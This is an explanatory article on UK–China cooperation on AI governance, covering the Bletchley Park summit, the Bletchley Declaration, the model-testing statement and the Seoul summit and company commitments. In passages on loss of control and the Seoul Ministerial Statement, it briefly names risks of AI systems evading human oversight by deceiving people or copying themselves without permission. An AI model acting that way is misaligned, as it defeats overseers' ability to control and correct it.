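# UK–China cooperation on AI governance: channels, results and obstacles since the Bletchley Park summit

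## Background: what Britain and China each want from AI governance

Since 2023 the United Kingdom and China have tried to work together on the governance of artificial intelligence, which covers the laws, standards, tests and international agreements that states use to steer the technology and limit its risks. The two countries start from unequal positions. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, and that British law does not reach them. Britain's assets are a government institute that tests such models, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and, in 2027, the presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

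### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a program that only analyses X-rays, a general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so its makers cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Because newer models replace the most capable ones, any agreement on frontier AI applies to a changing set of systems.

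English speakers usually distinguish AI safety from AI security. Safety concerns accidental harm, including a system escaping human control. Security concerns deliberate misuse or attack, such as using a model to break into a hospital's network, or stealing the model. The British government shifted its emphasis towards security in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).

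Chinese speakers use one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", and the same word appears in the Chinese term for national security. In English, Chinese officials sometimes use the two words together. Sun Xiaobo, the coordinator for AI affairs at China's Foreign Ministry, spoke of the "safety and security risks" of AI in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026). The overlap can also cause confusion about what the two countries are discussing. A Chinese official who agrees to discuss AI *anquan* may have in mind disinformation and threats to political order as well as runaway systems, while the British official may have come to talk about tests for dangerous capabilities.

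Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 2 talks involve only people outside government, such as scientists and retired officials, who can try out ideas without committing anyone. Track 1.5 talks mix serving officials with outside experts.

### Britain: testing by consent

Britain has no general statute on AI. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking, and no authority licenses the underlying model. The government relies on AISI to test frontier models, which it does with the developers' consent and often before release.

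Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) compare this work to crash-testing a car in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They see AISI as a source of leverage for Britain, which does not know on what terms it will get access to the best American and Chinese systems. They report that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models from the American developer Anthropic.

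That leverage depends on the goodwill of companies. In September 2026 The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* cited reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Two months later the Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

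Ministers have moved towards legislation without promising that bill. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The legal changes then under study concerned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities.

Britain also relies on its allies, above all the United States. The Cabinet Office said AISI began evaluating the newest models in autumn 2026 after work with the developers and the American government. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, said this access is partly why the British government will want to remain "in lock step" with the United States. He was criticising Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, for staying out of a plan for global AI rules that Norway and Finland led and more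 than 20 countries supported.

Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports both that criticism and Burnham's offer to the UN General Assembly. Burnham wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He described Britain as America's closest ally, spoke of friends in the European Union, and said of China only that "we work with" it. The British government calls the allies and partners with which it shares sensitive information "like-minded countries", and China is not among them.

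### China: rules for services at home, the United Nations abroad

China has binding rules on particular AI services. In his August 2026 speech, Sun said that China had first issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, had then published an AI Safety Governance Framework, and was now speeding up work on AI legislation. The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer AI-generated text, images or similar content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that keeps its model in-house. China therefore imposes legal duties where Britain makes requests, but those duties apply to services the public can use, whereas AISI tries to test models before anyone outside the company has them.

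The Global AI Governance Initiative is China's basic text on its aims abroad for AI governance. President Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries linked to China's overseas infrastructure programme (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN forwarded it to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). Britain made its own bid to lead on AI governance with the Bletchley Park summit, which opened on 1 November.

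Much of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) would fit in a British document. It calls for tests graded by level of risk, for systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also proposes joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

Other passages allude to the United States without naming it. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and it opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. The obvious reference is to American limits on exports of advanced chips. The objection to exclusive groups could also cover like-minded countries that test models together and keep the results from China. China also strongly emphasises sovereignty, objecting to the use of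 AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's "social systems and social order". This shows the wide sense of *anquan*, since a British negotiator would not normally treat threats to a social system as an AI safety issue.

The Initiative also states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, repeated the point at Bletchley Park, according to the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety*. China's diplomacy therefore includes capacity building, which means helping developing countries gain AI skills, computing power and institutions.

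China also favours working through the United Nations, where developing countries hold most of the seats. In the Initiative, China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and Sun called the UN "the main channel for global AI governance". Britain takes part in UN work but has put more effort into meetings it can host and set the agenda for.

### Who handles AI diplomacy

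China's Foreign Ministry publishes the country's positions on AI governance and sends Sun, as coordinator, to present them. The Ministry of Science and Technology also has a role, as Wu's presence at Bletchley Park indicates.

Until the summer of 2026, responsibility for AI in Britain lay with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak's government had created in 2023. Burnham broke up the department within days of taking office. AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Narayan became minister for AI, a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, with the right to attend cabinet, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new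 government*.

Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, but *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives its remit as public services and economic growth. The fact sheet names no lead department for AI diplomacy. The Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office seem to share the work, with the prime minister handling much of it himself. In November Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee that he will chair.

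### Relations since the 2010s

Political relations have swung widely. David Cameron's government courted China in what became known as the golden era, and Xi made a state visit in 2015. Accounts of the later decline differ. *Xi Holds Phone Talks with British PM* (Chen, Shen and Sun, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper *Global Times*, attributes Britain's volatility after Brexit to strategic anxiety, "domestic anti-China forces" and American influence. *Starmer and Xi call for deeper U.K.-China ties* (Michigan Public, 2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the decline to claims that China spied in Britain, Beijing's support for Russia against Ukraine, and the suppression of liberties in Hong Kong, which Britain ruled until 1997.

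Boris Johnson, prime minister from 2019 to 2022, offered citizenship to as many as 3 million Hong Kong residents in response to the crackdown. In July 2020 he also banned equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei after first approving it, according to the American broadcaster KRDO. Sunak invited China to the Bletchley Park summit while relations were poor, so talks on AI do not seem to require good relations.

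Keir Starmer, who became prime minister when Labour won the July 2024 election, said that Britain had "blown hot and cold" on China for years and that he rejected a choice between a golden age and an ice age in relations. His foreign secretary, David Lammy, presented a review of China policy to the Commons in June 2025 and said that not engaging with China was "no choice at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Starmer's trip to Beijing in January 2026 was the first by a British prime minister since 2018 (Mazumdaru and Hallam, 2026, *UK's Keir Starmer visits China as Beijing courts US allies*).

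Burnham replaced him on 20 July 2026 and made Ed Miliband foreign secretary. In response, a Chinese spokesman said that China's policy towards Britain was consistent, according to Global Times' *China’s policy and position on developing China-UK relations are consistent* (2026). Xi and Burnham spoke by phone on 8 September, and each government published its own summary of the call. In the Chinese summary, which Chen and colleagues quote, Burnham promised continuity and Xi asked for closer coordination in the UN, the G20 and the World Trade Organization. The British summary, which appears in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi tells UK’s Burnham they have more common interests than differences*, combined "pragmatic cooperation" with a list of British concerns, including domestic security, Russia's war in Ukraine and human rights. Xi's mention of the G20 has some relevance to AI because Burnham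 wants G20 leaders to reach an AI agreement in Manchester in 2027.

### The case for talking, and the sceptic's reply

Supporters of cooperation start with dangers that neither government can keep out alone. One is loss of control, in which an AI system evades the people who are supposed to oversee it. Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he proposed a principle for all nations: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". China used very similar wording in 2023. The similarity proves little so far, because neither government has said in these texts how anyone would measure control or who would check a developer's claim to have it.

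British and Chinese interests look closer still on misuse by non-state groups. The Initiative names terrorists and transnational criminals, and the Commons committee cites Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for attack methods and biological weapons. But Britain also fears misuse by the Chinese state. In November 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and judged China likely the best equipped to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The two governments can both want to stop terrorists and still withhold from each other the knowledge of attack methods that would help them do it.

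Britain's most practical reason to talk to China is perhaps the risk of accidents that cross borders. The Cabinet Office has warned that a major incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments plan for. Chinese developers also increasingly publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Commons committee expects the low cost of these models to speed adoption, possibly deep inside the British economy, and notes that they are hard to control after release. If so, Britain has an interest in how Chinese companies test them before release, but it has no legal power to require testing.

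Politicians of both main parties have accepted some version of this case. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the Conservative deputy prime minister, told the *Financial Times* that he did not think "meaningful multilateralism" was possible without engaging China, though he insisted that he understood the security implications (TodayHeadline, *AI poses ‘bracing test’ to multilateral system, says UK deputy prime minister*). Kerry Brown, who directs the Lau China Institute at King's College London, goes further in *Critics of Keir Starmer's trip to China* (2026). He argues that China has advanced so far in fields such as AI that staying away is much riskier for Britain than engaging.

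Many people in Westminster object to engagement with China. Sunak faced a backlash over this in his own party in 2023, after news that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, said in 2026 that Starmer's visit to China was not in the national interest and that she would not have gone.

Applied to AI, the sceptic's argument is that talks give Beijing status and information in exchange for little. China gains standing as a responsible power by taking part. Its experts may learn what British testers look for and which weaknesses they find, including some in American models that AISI sees only because American companies trust it. In return, China can sign a non-binding text whose principles it had already published for its own purposes.

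The point about status seems weaker, because China is already a permanent member of the Security Council and one of the two leading AI powers, so a British invitation adds limited status. The worry about information is more serious, but how serious depends on the channel. A discussion of general principles reveals very little, while a joint test of a model could reveal a lot. The sceptic would have to reconsider how much China gives up by cooperating if China did something it would not have done anyway, such as opening an unreleased model to foreign testers or promptly reporting a serious accident.

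## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day China joined Britain, the United States, 25 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed to work with AI companies on testing new models.

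### The dispute over the invitation

Britain first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", according to a September 2023 Financial Times article. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, favoured engagement with China. He visited Beijing on 30 August and said that isolating the country would be a mistake. Many people saw the visit as an attempt to repair relations and prepare for a possible meeting at the G20 summit in New Delhi, according to China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023).

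The improvement did not last. In September, news of the parliamentary researcher's arrest on suspicion of spying set off the Conservative backlash against Sunak's policy of engagement. The state-run China Daily blamed "anti-China forces" in London for the change of mood. Six weeks before the summit opened, the newspaper was already complaining in its headline about the prospect of partial participation.

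The government invited China anyway. LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported the invitation on 19 September, and Cleverly defended it by saying that China was a leading nation in AI. "We can't pretend China is not going to be active in these issues," he told the Financial Times at the UN General Assembly. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the newspaper that officials were still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation.

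Experts outside government also disagreed about whether to invite China. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, describes one discussion. Several attendees at the discussion thought the summit might be a brief chance to bring China into global AI governance, since bodies such as the G7 were likely to leave it out. They also thought that China's AI policy might be open to outside influence only for a time, and that China would be more inclined to reject principles if Western states began writing them without it. One attendee opposed the invitation.

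The dispute peaked on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. Dowden confirmed that morning that China had accepted its invitation (LBC, *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*, 2023), but Sunak would not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would attend (LBC, *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*). In a speech at the Royal Society, Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said that no serious AI strategy was possible without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He wanted the summit to produce the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks because, he said, countries needed a shared understanding of those risks to address them together (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023).

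Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him the same day asking him to reconsider. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security" and had used technology to oppress millions of people. Given China's attitude to international law, she wrote, "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed", according to HuffPost's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Truss also cited Dowden's own decision, as digital secretary in 2020, to remove Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks, and thought the same concerns should have guided the invitations (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader,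 compared the invitation to "letting the cat in with canaries", according to Dao Insights.

Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, answered the security objection by distinguishing work on AI safety from sharing technology. In City A.M.'s *UK minister*, he said that the summit would deal with AI safety and that Britain would not want to share innovation in AI "with anybody but our allies". He also argued that the world would not be safe if China and everyone else had different methods of ensuring safety.

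Truss and Sunak were partly arguing about different things. Truss's objection was about trust, and it is strongest against an agreement that depends on China keeping a promise nobody can check. Sunak argued that an account of the risks is incomplete if it leaves out one of the two main AI powers, whether or not that power is trustworthy. Camrose's distinction would work for a discussion of general risks, but it is hard to maintain for testing, because a tester who knows how to make a model produce dangerous instructions also knows how to misuse the model.

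Chinese commentators understood that Britain needed China to attend. Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that China's absence would be a huge blow to the summit.

### China on the first day

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, represented the Chinese government. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, but not Huawei, along with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group.

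Wu spoke at the opening plenary, with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, beside him. Relations between Washington and Beijing were tense, and Raimondo's department had recently announced new limits on sales of Nvidia's advanced H800 and A800 chips to China (NBC DFW, *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023)). Raimondo said from the same stage that countries "can and must search for global solutions to global problems" even while they compete (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023)).

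Wu repeated China's position that all countries have equal rights to develop AI. He offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides" and offered to contribute to an international mechanism for governing the technology. Coulter, Sandle and James, reporting the speech for Reuters, wrote that he also called for countries to share AI knowledge and release the technologies to the public "on open source terms". Open release probably served Chinese interests, since American controls were making it harder for Chinese companies to build advanced systems of their own.

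RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes an English version in which Wu made the development of AI conditional on "ensuring social security". He presumably meant the security of society, one of the wider senses of *anquan*, but the English phrase can also be read as referring to welfare payments.

The rest of the delegation's message drew on China's broader diplomacy. The delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier, and asked for developing countries to have more representation in AI governance. It also wanted governments to attach "equal importance to development and security", according to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua added that the delegation joined the discussions on AI safety and would hold bilateral talks with unnamed "relevant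 countries".

Donelan called China's attendance a "massive" gesture. She compared AI to climate change, where countries acting separately do not get the result they want.

### The Bletchley Declaration, clause by clause

In the opening clauses of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries affirm that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" from design to use. They welcome work to promote economic growth and protect human rights and fundamental freedoms. They hope AI will help with health, education, food security and the climate, and link these hopes to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

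The countries also note that AI already affects areas of everyday life such as housing, employment, education and justice, and they recognise a need to address fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human oversight, among other matters. They add that AI able to manipulate content or generate deceptive content may create unforeseen risks.

The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes some narrow, single-purpose systems whose capabilities could cause harm. It warns of deliberate misuse and of unintended "issues of control", meaning that a system does not do what people intended. The signatories are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. They accept that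 the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that such harm is hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

The commitments are much weaker than this description of the danger suggests. On frontier risks, the countries resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation to identify risks, understand them and "as appropriate act", through existing international forums and future AI safety summits. They say that governments should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which sounds like Sunak's refusal to "rush to regulate". Governments may classify AI systems by risk, but "where appropriate" and according to national circumstances and law. The countries note that cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct is relevant, but they do not promise to write any.

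In a separate clause, the countries welcome policies that help developing countries build AI capacity and narrow the gap with richer ones. Capacity building was a Chinese priority, though it presumably also appealed to Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and other countries at the summit.

Under the Bletchley Declaration, companies that develop unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and other measures. The governments that agreed to it encourage "context-appropriate transparency" about how developers plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities.

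The countries then set a two-part agenda. The first part is to identify risks of shared concern and build a scientific understanding of them. The second is for each country to develop its own policies in response, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that approaches may differ. This second part covers transparency by developers, ways of measuring and testing safety, and expertise inside government. The countries also promise to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, continue a global dialogue, and meet again in 2024.

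The Declaration has no means of enforcement. No institution checks what governments or companies do, countries do not have to report on their progress, and governments face no penalty for doing nothing. It also does not require developers to test their models, show the results to a government, or delay a release after a bad result.

The countries also set no threshold for frontier AI, such as an amount of computing power used in training or a specified dangerous ability. The comparison with "today's most advanced models" is ambiguous. If "today" means November 2023, nearly every leading model released since then qualifies. If the standard moves with the technology, only a few models qualify at any time, and somebody has to decide which ones. The text does not cover military AI or export controls for chips, two subjects on which China and the United States would have struggled to agree.

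### What Chinese and Western scientists asked for

A group of academics had published a more demanding text on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. It came out of a meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, also signed it.

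The statement, published in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), calls for several things missing from the Declaration:

- Governments should make people register models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and versions built from them.
- Independent auditors should examine the safety and information security of frontier developers.
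- Governments should define "red lines" that trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, and developers should satisfy regulators before deployment that a system will not cross them.
- Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety.

The signatories also wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", which is stronger than anything in the Declaration. Several of the Chinese academics who signed were also attending the summit, according to a Financial Times report quoted in a forum discussion, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The newspaper said the group wanted an international regulatory body, but the signatories wrote of an "international coordination process", which is much vaguer.

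The statement is good evidence that senior Chinese and Western researchers could agree on specific rules, but much weaker evidence of the position of the Chinese government, which had not signed it. Zeng works at a state institution, so his signature may suggest that Beijing did not mind, but Wu's call for open-source release suggests a different approach from compulsory registration of open-source copies. Britain was no closer to the scientists' position, since Sunak had just called his presumption against early regulation "a point of principle".

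### The second day: model testing without China

On 2 November Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called a small group of "like-minded senior representatives" of governments. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, and the president of the European Commission took part. The meeting produced a statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which had these participants:

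- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after deployment. The tests should cover capabilities that could threaten national security, public safety or society. The governments planned to invest in their own testing expertise, work towards shared methods and standards, and consider exchanging staff. They also planned to share results with other countries where a company would deploy the model, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Britain contributed AISI, newly founded as the AI Safety Institute, whose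 first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024.

This text was also voluntary, and much of it consists of plans, but it is more specific than the Declaration. It identifies which companies will cooperate, what the tests should look for and who will build the capacity to run them. Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit's attendee list but not among the ten companies.

When a reporter asked why Britain had not invited China to discuss testing, Sunak replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit. He said this fitted a policy of engaging where possible while protecting Britain against risks, as Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters. Dowden had been more direct the day before, telling Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join".

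On 3 November, China's science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on the summit's second day, which China had at first seemed to miss. Britain had not listed him among the participants, and he was absent from the official handshakes and the group photograph. The ministry referred questions to the British organisers, and a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* offered possible reasons for the silence. Britain may have wanted to present a united front when China did not back the testing agreement, or protocol may have mattered because Wu was junior to the other participants.

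Accounts differ on what Wu attended. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* reports that he joined closed-door meetings of government leaders, while his ministry described a ministerial meeting. Britain held ministerial roundtables that day, separate from the leaders' session on testing. Dowden chaired one on priorities for the next five years, and Donelan and Cleverly chaired others on future collaboration, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Wu may have attended one of these, which would fit his ministry's account and explain his absence from the testing statement.

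It is also unclear whether Britain kept China out of the testing agreement or China turned it down. The Chinese ministry declined to tell Reuters why China had not agreed to the proposal, but China may never have been offered it. Britain seems more likely to have kept China out, because Sunak's and Dowden's remarks suggest that it had decided to do so in advance, and the participants planned to work with governments that had "aligned interests".

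China was one of 18 countries, out of the 28 that endorsed the Declaration, that did not join the testing statement. The others included India, Brazil, Israel and Switzerland. China's absence mattered more than theirs because of the models its companies were developing. Under the statement, each government is responsible for outside evaluation of models developed in its own country, so none of the governments that joined took on any task concerning Chinese models.

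### What each side conceded, and what the summit produced

China's main concession was to take part on British terms. It prefers to discuss AI governance at the United Nations, yet it came to a summit where Britain had chosen the guests and the focus on frontier risk. It accepted language on catastrophic harm and human rights. It also accepted the arrangements for the second day without public protest, even though its state media had warned in September against anything less than full participation. It conceded less on substance, because its own Initiative already called for human control of AI and for testing by level of risk.

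In return, Wu had a prominent place on the first day, and the Declaration referred to national circumstances, existing international forums and developing countries in terms that China could welcome. It uses the word "inclusive" six times. The text omits several Chinese requests: a statement that all countries have equal rights to develop AI, a commitment to open-source release and criticism of exclusive groups.

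Sunak's invitation to China caused a quarrel in his own party, and he accepted a declaration weak enough for everyone to sign. He gave away little that was sensitive. A week before the summit he had promised to make the new institute's work "available to the world", but the testing statement put conditions on sharing results.

All the follow-up was multilateral. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits, and the countries at Bletchley Park, including China, backed an expert report on frontier AI led by Bengio (UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023)). The Declaration created no bilateral arrangement between Britain and China, such as regular meetings of officials or a way to report accidents.

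In his closing speech, Sunak said of the critics who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything, "Both were wrong" (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He was right about the second group, but China's signature did not refute the first, who had not predicted that it would refuse to sign. Truss claimed that China would not keep its word, and the Declaration cannot settle that because it requires so little of signatories that a breach would be hard to identify. Her preference for working with allies also proved compatible with inviting China, since the allies reached their own agreement the next day. If the worry was that China would learn secrets, the separate session on testing was a sensible precaution.

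Outside observers judged the summit by what they thought it was for. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credited Britain with including China and so creating a continuing forum rather than another version of the G7, in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023). *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found "good optics, less substance". Six months after the summit, 25 leading AI scientists judged that governments had made too little progress in protecting people from the technology's risks, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024).

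Both assessments seem fair. Getting China and the United States to describe the same dangers in one text was worth doing, and it probably could not have happened at the G7. But the summit fell short of Camrose's standard. He had said it would not be safe for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another, and under the testing agreement Britain and its partners would work on shared methods without China.

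## The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley Park, the summits moved to Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. China took part each time, but the British and Chinese governments endorsed the same text only in New Delhi.

### Seoul: two government texts without China

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Each session produced a separate text.

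Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China was not among them, and the same eleven participants had already agreed on model testing without it at Bletchley Park. The wording would also have been awkward for Beijing, because the leaders wanted cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values" and supported a code of conduct for AI developers that came from the G7.

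The Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex, set out the leaders' plans for joint work on the science of AI safety. This might include sharing information about what models can do, monitoring accidents and writing tests together. The leaders also hoped to build a network "among key partners" and to promote "research security", which usually means keeping sensitive research away from hostile states and others who could misuse it.

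A broader group of 27 countries and the EU signed the second text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China and Brazil did not sign, although both had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

Ministers were more specific about dangerous capabilities than governments had been six months earlier. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without added safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also recognised their "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries.

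China took part in the Seoul summit in person, according to the notes to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government press release that closed the summit. China's delegation included people from government, universities, civil society and leading companies, and it joined that day's discussions on AI safety. Britain said it looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work", but did not explain why China had not signed.

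Judging by the text, China may not have signed because that would have meant accepting a role in promoting outside evaluations of Chinese models, which it had not done at Bletchley Park. The ministers also relied heavily on AI safety institutes, and China had no counterpart until it launched CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, around the time of the Paris summit. Human rights language seems a less likely obstacle, because China had accepted some at Bletchley Park. China could also have welcomed the passages on capacity building and on sharing AI's benefits fairly.

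### The company commitments and Zhipu's signature

One Chinese company, the start-up Zhipu (now known as Z.ai), was among the 16 that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. Britain and South Korea had arranged the commitments, and the other signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and which risks it would consider "intolerable". According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, in extreme cases a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. Companies would set these thresholds with advice from "trusted actors", including their home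 governments where appropriate. For Zhipu, that would mean the Chinese government, so the commitments gave Britain no say over a Chinese company's thresholds.

The commitments are voluntary, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and nobody can penalise a company for ignoring them. They still went further than anything China's government had signed, because an outsider can check whether a company has published a framework.

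Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that Zhipu ranked third among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer does not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. Several Chinese experts welcomed the result. Yi Zeng, who had signed the scientists' statement before Bletchley Park, said that companies' thresholds needed to be "interoperable", so that each developer could understand what the others considered an unacceptable risk.

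In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made the AI Safety Commitments, a set of domestic promises similar to those made in Seoul. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry led the work. Singer finds some of the wording identical to the Seoul text and thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese commitments. Both sets of companies promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses and to be open about the models' limits. The Chinese companies added promises on data security and open-source releases, but the Seoul text puts much more emphasis on red lines that would stop a release. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive while it was trying to encourage the industry.

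If Singer is right about the inspiration, this is one of the clearer effects of British AI diplomacy on China, and it happened without the Chinese government's signature. But Chinese companies left out the part of the Seoul text that would have burdened them most.

More Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that Britain's updated list of signatories included several, among them MiniMax, a developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

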